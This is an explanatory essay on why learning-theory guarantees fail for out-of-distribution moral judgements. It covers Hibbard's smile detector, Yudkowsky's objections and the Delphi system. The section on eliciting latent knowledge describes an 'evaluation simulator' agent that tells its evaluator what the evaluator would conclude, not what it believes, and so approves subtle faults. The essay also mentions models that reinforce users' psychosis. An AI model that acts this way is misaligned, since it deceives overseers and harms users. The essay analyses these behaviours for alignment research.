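# Why statistical learning guarantees do not cover out-of-distribution moral decisions

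## What a learning guarantee promises, and for which decisions

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well a rule learned from examples will do on new cases. Its best-known results are upper bounds on the rule's error rate. They apply wherever someone can supply examples with right answers, and moral judgement fits that description well enough to try. People read short accounts of actions and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable, and a computer fits a rule to their marks. Given enough marked accounts, the theory gives an upper limit on how often the rule will disagree with the people who marked them.

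The bound on error holds for new accounts that come from the same source as the old ones, but many moral decisions come from a different source. They may involve technology newer than the examples, or people who live differently from those the examples describe. A system that acts on its own verdicts also changes the situations it faces next. Researchers call such cases out-of-distribution. The simplest proof in learning theory shows why the bounds don't cover them.

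### Learning from labelled cases

Supervised learning means learning from examples labelled with the right answer. For instance, a classifier might learn to read a short description of an action ("a nurse tells a patient that the injection will not hurt, knowing that it will") and output "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the parts of such a problem with the example of a traveller who must learn to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness. The same parts apply directly to the classifier.

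The cases are all the descriptions the classifier might receive, and the labels are its two possible answers. A panel of people supplies the right label for each training case. How fully those labels determine the moral concept behind them is a separate problem. The hypothesis class H is the set of rules the learning algorithm can choose from. A loss function scores a single answer, and the simplest assigns 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one.

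The trouble comes from the remaining part, the training distribution D, which is the probability distribution that the training examples are drawn from. If the descriptions come from an advice forum, D gives high probability to quarrels about weddings and rent, and very little to triage in a field hospital. The error of a rule, also called its risk, is the probability that the rule answers wrongly on a random case from D.

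D is usually unknown, and nobody needs to know it. The algorithm receives only a sample of n labelled cases. The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption connects this sample to D by treating each case as drawn independently from D. The next case the classifier is used on is also assumed to be such a draw.

### A bound for a finite class

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the definition that the field still builds on. It requires a procedure that, with high probability, produces a program that is nearly always right. This is usually called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, and it allows for two kinds of failure. The sample may be unrepresentative, so the procedure may fail altogether with some small probability δ. Even a representative sample misses fine details of the distribution D, so the learned rule may have some small error ε.

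The textbook proof for a finite class H assumes that H contains a perfect rule, one that agrees with the panel on every case that D can produce. The algorithm picks any rule in H that fits all n examples, and there is always at least one because the perfect rule fits them. The algorithm fails only if it picks a bad rule, meaning one with an error above ε, that fits the examples by luck.

A bad rule answers a random case correctly with probability below 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the bad rule survives all n examples with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them survives is no larger than the sum of their separate chances, |H|·e^(−εn). Require that sum to be at most δ, take logarithms, and the condition becomes

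n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits the sample has an error on D of at most ε.

Suppose H contains every rule that a 1,000-bit program (about 125 characters of text) can express. Then |H| is 2^1000, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, but its natural logarithm is only about 693. A δ of 0.001 adds 6.9. For an ε of 0.01, the formula requires 70,006 labelled descriptions. Doubling the number of rules would add only about 69 descriptions, while halving the tolerated error would double the total.

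If no rule in H is perfect, 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples (about 14 million here) are enough to bring the learned rule's error on D within ε of the lowest error of any rule in H.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that the same kind of bound also holds for an infinite class exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, as the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

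The formula is much less useful for the models people now build. A network with a billion parameters of 64 bits each belongs to a class of up to 2^(64 billion) rules, so the formula requires more than four trillion labelled moral judgements. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, report that it remains unclear, after much investigation, whether explanations of this type apply to practical neural networks. Newer bounds can do better, but according to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) they are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the problem.

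A held-out test avoids most of this by fixing the rule first and then trying it on fresh draws from D. With only one rule to consider, ln|H| is zero, and 691 fresh cases without a mistake support the same 1% error bound at the same confidence, however large the network. This is probably the guarantee that matters in practice, and it depends on D just as much.

### Where the training distribution enters the conclusion

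The sample comes from D, and the error in the result is also a probability under D. The proof requires the same distribution in both places, because the step that eliminates bad rules works only if a rule that errs often on future cases would also have erred often on the examples.

Textbooks call the bound "distribution-free" because it holds whatever D is. But Blumer and colleagues first fix a distribution, then draw the examples from it and measure the error by that same distribution. In Valiant's illustration, an urn holds marbles of 1,000 types. About 201,000 random draws are enough to be 99% sure of having seen types that make up all but 1% of the marbles, whatever the proportions, but we learn nothing from them about a second urn.

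Suppose the moral classifier, trained on the advice forum, errs on 1% of cases there, and these are exactly the cases where the affected person cannot give consent, such as someone with advanced dementia. A chain of nursing homes then adopts it. Such cases make up 40% of what the staff type in, so the classifier's error rate there is 40%. The classifier's rule and the right answer to each description are the same as before. But the proof limited the total probability of the mistakes under D, and those same mistakes are forty times as probable in the new population.

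This is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes while the right answer to each case stays the same. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) chose this definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding that earlier authors had used the term in incompatible ways. They also note that the mismatch can exist from the start if researchers collect examples from whoever is easiest to reach. Students at the researcher's own university are then over-represented, and prisoners may not appear at all.

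Concept shift is a change in the right answer to the same described case. "A man with a slight cough visits his grandmother in her care home" was acceptable to most people in April 2019 and unacceptable to most in April 2020, because a fact that the description leaves out had changed. If the right answer flips on 30% of cases, a rule that used to be perfect is now wrong on 30% of them. Only new labels would reveal the problem, because the mix of incoming descriptions has not changed.

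Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside situations in which both things change at once, on the grounds that these are rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Such situations seem fairly common in moral decisions, since an event like a pandemic changes both what people do and what they ought to do.

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) say that the guarantees extend beyond i.i.d. data to stationary data, but not much further. In stationary data, examples may depend on one another, but the statistical properties of their source don't change over time.

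### Cases that the training source never produces

In the nursing homes, the difficult cases still made up 1% of D. The problem is worse for cases that D never produces. The support of a distribution is the set of cases it gives positive probability. (For continuous data, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability.) If the training descriptions date from 1995, "a man has software speak in his dead mother's voice to comfort his father" is outside the support.

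Suppose a second labelling agrees with the panel's on the support of D and gives the opposite answer everywhere else. Any sample from D has the same labels under both, so the algorithm returns the same rule. On the voice-cloning case, that rule is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. The quantities in the bound, n, |H|, ε and δ, are also the same, so no bound that uses only these quantities can distinguish the two labellings.

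Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this also undermines earlier bounds for shifted populations, not just the basic PAC result. Those bounds include a term for how much the right answers differ between the old population and the new one. Outside the old support, the old answers are undefined, so the term can take any value and no amount of data can estimate it. Chen and Xia instead compare each new case with nearby training cases, which requires a measure of distance between cases. Choosing that measure for moral cases is itself a moral decision, because somebody has to decide whether the cloned voice is closer to a photograph on the mantelpiece or to a forged letter.

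The two-labellings argument is the core of a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it by counting labellings of bowls of oatmeal, and the same count works for actions. Suppose we describe an action by whether the actor lies, whether somebody gets hurt, and whether the affected person agreed. That makes eight possible descriptions. If we give an algorithm the labels of six, four labellings of the remaining two are still possible. Whatever the algorithm answers, it is right on both under one of these labellings, right on one under two of them, and wrong on both under the last. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general statement by the same counting. With two labels, any given unseen case is acceptable under exactly half of the labellings that fit the data.

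Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David turn the count into a theorem about D. For any learning algorithm, and any sample size below half the number of possible cases, there is a distribution and a labelling on which the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of ending with an error of 12.5% or more, even though some other algorithm would learn that labelling easily. The difficulty arises because every labelling is allowed, not because the distribution shifts, and it explains why H has to be restricted. Such a restriction is an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the data. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that the learning guarantees hold only relative to the choice of inductive bias.

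*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) shows that few training mistakes, a small VC dimension and a large sample do not together make a small error on unseen cases probable. This result and the PAC bound are both correct, though they appear to conflict, because they rest on different assumptions. Wolpert treats all labellings as equally likely. A rule from a small class will then almost never fit a large sample, and when one does, the fit is a coincidence and the rule can be expected to fail on half of the unseen cases. The PAC bound avoids this by assuming that H contains a good rule, a premise that comes from outside the data.

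A learning guarantee does not show that a small, simple class of rules will extend sensibly to new cases. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a textbook exercise that takes any class of yes-or-no rules and reverses every rule's answer on a chosen set of cases. The new class has the same number of rules and the same VC dimension, so the bounds are identical. If the set is every description that mentions a technology invented after 1995, one class extends the panel's judgements to those cases as most people would, and the other reverses them.

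Valiant's original definition is an exception to this. He required that the learned program never wrongly answer yes on any input, and he used D only to measure wrong no answers. Blumer and colleagues give an example. A man counts as being of medium build if his height and weight both lie within certain limits, which form a rectangle on a chart. The algorithm draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. Because the true rectangle contains all of those examples, it also contains the smaller rectangle, so the learned rule never wrongly classifies a man as medium, even in a country from which it has no data. With 3,318 examples, its wrong no answers make up at most 1% of D, with 99.9% confidence.

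A moral classifier on this plan would approve only actions that lie among those people have already approved, and it would reject nearly everything strange. This guarantee holds outside the training distribution, but it assumes that the acceptable actions form exactly a rectangle in the chosen features. If the true region of acceptable actions has a hole, the classifier approves the unacceptable actions inside it.

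### Averages and single decisions

Even without distribution shift, an error of 1% is an average over D. A classifier that makes 100 independent decisions at that rate has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong, and we cannot tell from the bound which ones.

A rule can also satisfy the bound and be wrong about every case of some kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than 1% of D. For rarer kinds, the sample may contain no examples to learn from. If one description in a million concerns whether to break quarantine to deliver a vaccine, a sample of 70,006 has a 93% chance of containing no such description. The case lies within the support of D, and the guarantee formally covers the population it belongs to, but the classifier's answer may still be a guess.

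The essay *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* makes this point about online learning, which does not assume a fixed distribution and limits the total number of mistakes over time. The limit does not restrict when the mistakes happen, so one could fall on a pivotal decision. The same worry applies to the PAC bound, perhaps more so, since pivotal decisions tend to be unusual.

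The other weakness, that zero-one loss treats disapproving of a harmless white lie as equal to approving of a poisoning, is easier to repair. A designer can instead assign a loss of 1 to the trivial mistake and 1,000 to the catastrophic one. The theory still applies, but it requires more examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that, when no perfect rule is available, the required sample grows with the square of the range of the loss, so a range of 1,000 multiplies the 14 million examples by a million. The increase is smaller if H contains a perfect rule. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 then keeps the average loss at or below 0.01 even if every mistake is catastrophic, and the formula gives a sample of about 70 million examples for that rate. In either case, somebody has to decide that approving of a poisoning is a thousand times as bad as misjudging a white lie, because no theorem supplies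 that number. The guarantee also still applies only to the average loss over D.

### What the lack of a guarantee implies

A learned rule can perform perfectly without a guarantee. In the two-labellings argument, the rule is right under one of the labellings, which may well be the true one. Ebtekar and colleagues take the no-free-lunch results very seriously, but still treat it as an empirical fact that living things and machines often learn well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the stronger reading of those results, that all algorithms are equally good. They argue that weighing every labelling equally assumes from the start that learning is impossible, and that nobody has a reason to assume this, whether the learner is judging papayas or promises.

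*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) argues, roughly, that no technology comes with a guarantee against a changing world. It separates systems that change the distribution of the world while optimising a goal from systems that learn from a fixed D and meet a drifting world only after release. Its definition does not count harm from the later drift against a system, because a definition that did would class every technology as unsafe, including combustion engines and cattle. This seems a fair way to sort kinds of blame, but the nursing homes can't use it to find out how often their classifier is wrong.

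Without a guarantee that covers a different population, a 1% error on D does not support any particular error rate there, whether the 1% comes from the formula or from a held-out test. Supporting one requires a premise that connects the two populations. That premise might be about how much the mix of cases has changed, or about how the right answers continue beyond the support of D. It can be reasonable, but a good track record alone cannot supply it. Ebtekar and colleagues apply their counting argument to the choice of inductive bias and reach the same result. Success on earlier problems is consistent with equally many ways for the next problem to turn out, unless we already assume that the next problem will resemble them.

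## Hibbard's smile detector and what labelled examples leave open

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using supervised learning to give superintelligent machines their values. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) wanted their basic emotion to be "unconditional love for all humans". Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the recogniser into much more intelligent machines. Human happiness would reinforce whatever these machines had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it.

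The recogniser works like the moral classifier, with "happy" and "unhappy" in place of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and any bound on its error has the same limit. But no person reviews its output before it affects the machine's behaviour. Engineers also finalise the recogniser before the superintelligence exists, so all its training examples come from a world without one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that such a machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be feasible to build recognisers that are more accurate than any human, and molecular pictures will not fool them. He argued that critics should not assume an implementation too poor to make distinctions "that are trivial to current humans".

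Engineers would presumably measure that accuracy on photographs and recordings of people, though, and not on objects that only a superintelligence could make.

According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard revised the plan in 2004 so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness would reinforce its other behaviour. This is an improvement in one respect, because people would keep supplying labels after the initial training and could reject a molecular smiley face when the machine first showed them one. But the machine would also have to recognise agreement, which it would presumably learn from examples too. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a machine that mass-produces whatever fits its learned concept of programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

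### Counting the concepts that fit

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) answers Hibbard's remark about trivial distinctions by separating two tasks. A computer can trivially tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a picture of a molecular smiley face by comparing the pixels. Deciding whether the second image belongs in the same category as the first is much harder. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side consists of 65,536 bits, with no additional bit that marks it as a smile.

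There are 2^65536 such images, a number with 19,729 digits. If a concept is any way of sorting all of them into "smile" and "not smile", each image can get either label, so there are 2^(2^65536) concepts. One labelled image rules out half of them, and each further image rules out half of those that remain. A million different labelled images therefore leave 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) concepts, and a learner with no preference among them would have to see every possible image to identify the right one. For this hypothesis class, the PAC formula requires about 69 labelled draws per possible image for a 1% error.

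Yudkowsky then gives an example in which the training data are three smiles, labelled positive, and four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. Later the machine, now superintelligent, encounters new items without labels: two frowns, two cats, a smile, two galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces.

All 2,048 ways to label the new items are consistent with the eleven old labels. Hibbard would want the labelling that accepts only the new smile, but another accepts both molecular faces as well. The training data don't determine which labelling the machine arrives at or which is correct. The machine's labelling depends on how it performs induction, while the correct one depends, according to Yudkowsky, on what the person who supplied the labels cares about.

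This is the two-labellings argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems, applied to a value. Yudkowsky also explains why someone as well informed as Hibbard would miss it. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular face is not a smile because of what he wants the machine to do, but to him the obviousness seems to come from the concept itself. Somebody sorting artworks might readily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. What counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the classification, which the photographs do not show.

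The essay also retells a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers supposedly took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained a neural network on half of each set. The network classified the other 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

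Yudkowsky had come across several versions of the story but never found an original source, and he calls it a parable that "might or might not be fact". It should not count as evidence about real networks. It is still quite an exact illustration, because the researchers in the story did the held-out test properly. A hundred correct answers out of a hundred support an error below 7% with 99.9% confidence, but only for photographs from the same source as the test set, and the Pentagon's came from another.

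Yudkowsky calls the problem "unpatchable", meaning that a solution would have to address its underlying cause rather than add a fix for each failure. He does not conclude that machines can't learn values.

### Missing labels and new considerations

The molecular smiley face has a correct label, but the training data do not determine it. Hibbard and Yudkowsky agree that it is not a happy human being. A developer who thought of this case in advance could largely remove the ambiguity by adding a few pictures of molecular faces to the training set, labelled negative. The difficulty is in thinking of it, and of all the other cases that nobody has imagined yet.

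Yudkowsky's other claim rests on the case of Terri Schiavo, a woman in Florida who lived with severe brain damage for fifteen years. Her husband and her parents fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube, and she died in 2005 after it was removed. Suppose somebody trains a system on labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, and then asks it whether ending Schiavo's life support is murder. No ancient Greek was ever in her condition, so the considerations that make her case hard had no influence on the labels.

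A better learner would not help here. Even if it worked out exactly how the labellers sorted each picture, it might find only a simple test, such as whether the person was still breathing. Schiavo was breathing, so the test classifies her as alive, but nobody in the dispute thought that her breathing settled the question. If asked to label her case, the labellers would not already have an answer and would have to start arguing, as people did in the actual case.

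This claim depends a lot on how little information the dataset contains. Photographs sorted into living and dead show almost nothing about why death matters, whereas a library of Greek law, medicine and philosophy would include views on who may end a life and what makes one worth living. In the dispute over removing Terri Schiavo's feeding tube, people mostly applied ideas that existed before feeding tubes did.

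Completely new considerations are probably rare. More often, familiar considerations that used to occur together occur separately for the first time. In ancient Greece, permanent loss of consciousness and loss of breath nearly always came within days of each other. A learner could not tell from the labels which of the two mattered, and the labellers had no reason to decide. A larger library would help a learner see that both considerations exist, but it might still not show which should prevail.

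The Schiavo case also shows that predicting what people would say is different from judging what is right. A system could predict very accurately what percentage of the public would take each side without answering the moral question. The prediction can at least be checked by asking people, once somebody has specified which people to ask and whether to ask them on the first day or after years of argument.

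It is harder to say how to check a moral judgement. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the correct classification depends on the preferences of the person asking or on "the idealized abstract dynamic you name 'right'". If it depends on the latter, a classifier that perfectly predicted everyone's present answers could still be wrong. The moral classifier's PAC bound therefore applies only to predicting the panel's answers, even for cases inside the training distribution.

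### Whether inductive bias closes the gap

The best reply to "Magical Categories" is that no real learner treats all 2^(2^65536) possible concepts alike, so their number is irrelevant. A neural network has strong inductive biases, which favour some of the rules that fit its data over others. If these biases resemble human ones, the network will extend a concept to new cases much as people do.

Yudkowsky accepts the first half of this. He concludes from the count that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". The disagreement is over which bias large networks have, and whether it matches ours in cases the data don't cover.

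Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that the match should be fairly good. He was responding to a podcast in which Yudkowsky described the space of possible minds as enormous, with humanity in one tiny corner. Pope replies that the size of a space is a poor guide to what one finds in it. Real high-dimensional data cluster on twisted surfaces with almost no volume, and he expects the minds that people could build soon to do the same.

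Some of Pope's evidence comes from experiments on neural networks. Researchers have joined parts of models from separate training runs and found that the combination works, which suggests that the runs arrived at similar internal representations. Others trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters in a network of nearly 30 million. Pope also argues that large models learn mostly from text that humans wrote, so they should end up closer to humans than their learning algorithms alone would make them.

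These results are evidence against the idea that a network chooses arbitrarily among all the concepts that fit its training data. They are weaker evidence about whether a network would accept the molecular smiley face as a smile. If every network trained on photographs of smiles accepted it, the training runs would be just as consistent as Pope describes, but they would all disagree with us. The 40-parameter result concerns learning to classify images, and it does not show how the classifier treats images unlike any it was trained on.

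Pope's essay also cites an experiment that bears more directly on unfamiliar cases. Researchers gave language models the same set of examples for a task but varied how much general text the models had been pretrained on. Models with less pretraining relied on memorisation and shallow shortcuts, while models with more pretraining learned broader rules from the same examples. So a network acquires part of its inductive bias from data, and a moral classifier built on a model pretrained on a large part of the internet starts with a very different bias from the network in the tank story. No theorem establishes how far this carries over to moral questions, so it has to be measured.

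Pope doubts that Hibbard's proposal would work, but denies that the molecular smiley face clearly refutes it. Yudkowsky assumes that a machine rewarded for smiles will come to seek whatever scores highest on its smile detector, which Pope thinks is probably false of realistic learners. In Pope's view, reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought were active when it arrived, so the result depends on which situations the machine encountered during training and what it was thinking in them. A machine that earned its rewards by helping people might come to value helping people. Pope writes that Yudkowsky's objection relies on beliefs about inductive biases that are "hard to articulate, and hard to test".

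That criticism seems right, and it applies to Pope's optimism too. Pope makes the related point that classical learning theory led many researchers to expect networks with far more parameters than examples to memorise their data and fail on new cases. They were wrong, in part because they took the lack of a useful bound as a prediction of failure.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares answer the inductive-bias reply on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, they grant that human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but say that "this doesn't help much". Their analogy is a million monkeys at typewriters. Asking for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors improves the chances astronomically, but the monkeys still won't produce it. They argue that caring about people in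 exactly the right way is a similarly narrow target. They add that present models already show strange drives that nobody intended, such as an apparent drive to keep psychotic users psychotic.

The analogy assumes much of what is in dispute. Monkeys type without any feedback, whereas training adjusts a network millions of times to fit its examples. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book as a whole relies on vague theory illustrated by "lengthy parables and analogies", and the complaint is fair here. The example of the psychotic users is better evidence because it concerns a trained system. It shows that large models do not always extend their training as their developers intended, but it does not show how often this happens.

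### Knowing what people mean and acting on it

Two years earlier, Matthew Barnett had made a more specific challenge in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which separates three things a machine might do with human values. It might understand them, meaning that the knowledge is somewhere inside it. It might give people a function they can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is. Or it might care about them and act accordingly.

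Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding, but he argues that they did describe the usable function as hard to obtain. In a 2017 talk, Soares presented Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of a machine with a badly specified goal. By 2023, anyone could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether flooding the room was a good idea, and its answers to ethical questions were generally reasonable. Barnett expected models to soon judge outcomes about as reliably as ordinary people, and he concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than before. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcomes it judges.

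Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He said the hard part was always getting something into the machine's preferences, as opposed to its predictive model.

In Hibbard's design, the recogniser is hard-wired early and determines what the machine pursues. Even if the machine later learns everything about people, including that none of them would call a molecular smiley face happy, nothing in the design uses that knowledge to correct the recogniser. If the recogniser accepts molecular faces as happy, the machine has a reason to make more of them, despite having learned that we would object.

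But the same design also supports Barnett. It needs a good recogniser before there is a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's 2008 essay presents this as a central obstacle: "The real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". By communication he meant conveying the boundaries of categories like "good", which no training data can fully mark out. Language models have made such communication much easier than the essay suggests, at least for ordinary cases.

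One participant in the discussion objected that a program can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good. That instruction is very short, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the machine's own reasoning and have access to everything the machine knows about the decision. Their reply does not establish that the machine would follow the model's advice.

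Another participant put the question in terms of inductive bias. If a machine already models the world well, the outcome depends on which of the goals that do well in training is simplest to express in terms of that model. That goal might be "what these people value" or "what makes these people press the approval button". Some commenters doubted that predicting and preferring are so distinct in a system like GPT-4, whose behaviour consists of its predictions. One of them granted that current models do care about our preferences, and said the issue was whether powerful ones would do so robustly, which includes generalising correctly and withstanding much stronger optimisation.

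Barnett's evidence is less informative about unfamiliar cases, because GPT-4's good answers were mostly to questions of the kind people already ask and write about. A current language model would almost certainly deny that a molecular smiley face is a happy person, but "Magical Categories" has been on the internet since 2008, so the example is probably in its training data, as are the Schiavo case and most of the arguments on each side. A fair test would need a case that nobody has written about. One commenter who was optimistic about using language models to define goals said that almost no one was discussing the important open question of how well their knowledge carries over to out-of-distribution contexts.

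### The honest agent and the evaluation simulator

A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) makes the underdetermination argument precise. The paper studies how developers can train a system to report what it believes when some of the questions are about things the developers cannot check, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021.

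Friedl and colleagues describe the system's environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The developers observe some of the variables, and the others are hidden, or latent. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. They define an agent as a map from every possible shift in the environment to a policy, and call it robustly capable if each of those policies is the best available. To be robustly capable, a weather-reporting agent rewarded for accuracy must stop reporting "no wind" once it learns that the wind gauge has jammed. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

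Their main example is an agent that judges whether pieces of computer code are correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, by assumption without mistakes. An honest agent reports whether it believes the code is correct, while what they call an evaluation simulator reports what the engineer would conclude. If there are 10,000 training examples and both agents are skilled enough to get all of them right, they receive the same reward and pass the same held-out tests, and any PAC bound on one holds equally for the other. If somebody then submits 1,000 programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest agent rejects them all and the simulator approves them all.

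The proof generalises this. Two goals are ambiguous on the training distributions if exactly the same policies are best for both. Suppose the right goal and a wrong one are ambiguous in this sense, and that on some other distribution every policy that is best for the wrong goal does very badly by the right one. If the training strategy may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. An evaluator who is perfect in training but fallible outside it creates this situation, because the same answers satisfy "agree with the truth" and "agree with the evaluator" until the evaluator errs.

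Imperfect feedback makes the problem worse. Suppose the engineer consistently misses one type of fault, which appears in 2% of the training examples. The honest agent then loses reward on those examples, while the simulator loses none. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable in this way, and the agent's answers affect the environment only through its reward, then every robustly capable agent is the simulator. With perfect feedback, the simulator is only a possible outcome. Random, unpredictable mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because an agent can't gain reward by imitating them.

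As stated in the abstract, the impossibility result is that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. The theorem also assumes that the strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. The result depends largely on this assumption, because if training may return any agent that performs perfectly, and the simulator is one of them, then it may return the simulator. Real training is probably not indifferent, which is Pope's point about inductive bias. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, might nearly always find the honest agent or nearly always find the simulator, and the theorem gives no probability for either. The theorem does show that we cannot tell from perfect scores which agent we have, so any confidence that the agent is honest has to come from knowing the training method's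 bias or from looking inside the system. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide part of the feedback.

For the moral classifier, the simulator is a system that has learned to predict what the panel would say. Suppose the panel reads a description of a loan scheme and finds it acceptable because no one on the panel understands the legal language of the clause that ruins the borrowers. The simulator would answer "acceptable", while an honest system that understood the clause would answer "unacceptable". They would differ here even if the panel had been right about every scheme in the training data.

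Here the hidden fact is about what the contract does, so the theorem applies fairly directly. It is less clear that the theorem applies to the moral part of a question. The proof assumes that the question has a true answer, which the evaluator can get wrong, and that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If "acceptable" means only "the panel would accept it", the two agents cannot differ. They can differ if the standard is what the panel would accept when fully informed and given time to think, and the training labels record only what the members thought when they gave them.

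## Delphi and Claude on unfamiliar moral cases

No theorem establishes how a trained system will extend its moral judgements to new cases, so researchers try to find out by training a model on some moral cases and testing it on others. A good score means more when the two sets differ more, but researchers call a test set "out-of-distribution" whether it contains a different kind of task or just the last fifty rows of the file that supplied the training cases.

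### Delphi and the judgements of a crowd

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, describes a working system that closely resembles the moral classifier. Delphi reads a short description such as "helping a friend spread fake news" and answers "it's bad". The team put it online in October 2021 and published the journal account in 2025. They built Delphi by training an 11-billion-parameter language model further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans.

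Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8% of held-out Norm Bank items, and GPT-4, given no examples, agreed on 79.5%. Automatic scoring on the test set of 98,627 items put Delphi's agreement at 93.2%. If those items were independent draws, we could be 99.9% confident that Delphi's error rate on further Norm Bank items is below 7.4%. They are not quite independent, because the team made many items by reversing others. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also appears as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the opposite label. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, so most of its ability probably came from the language model it was built on.

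To test Delphi beyond the Norm Bank, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add context to a simple action. For example, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but fine if you live in the middle of nowhere. Added context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and by the right amount in 74.5% of cases. The combinations were new to Delphi, but they involved the kind of everyday matters that fill the Norm Bank, such as lawns, phone calls and crying babies.

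Visitors to Delphi's website asked it about stranger things, and Jiang and colleagues report that it makes mistakes people rarely make, on queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". It also called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. In a separate test, the team combined 213 social groups with 38 human rights to make statements like "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%, so Delphi may partly have been describing the world as it is. Training Delphi on another 200,000 judgements about visitors' queries roughly halved the original 1.3% rate.

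Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded to the first version of Delphi in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argue that nobody could reasonably expect such a model to do more than mimic the population that supplied its data, even if it has low error on held-out data. They also object to treating an average of opinions as ethics, because people reach their moral views through debate and dissent.

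Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires and found that its answers roughly matched the morality of a young American. The answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty and authority. They endorsed every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but none that allowed harming somebody for the greater good.

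Talat and colleagues are right that Delphi learned to predict people's verdicts rather than what is right. For unfamiliar cases, their criticism may even be too generous, because Delphi can fail to predict those verdicts too. Hardly any crowdworker would approve of genocide to create jobs, yet Delphi got that query wrong, probably because nobody had thought to put such questions in the Norm Bank.

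### Making a test harder without new labellers

The Norm Bank includes part of the earlier ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a "hard" one. To build the hard set, they ran small language models on candidate items and discarded the items that were easy for them. This removes many items whose wording gives the answer away.

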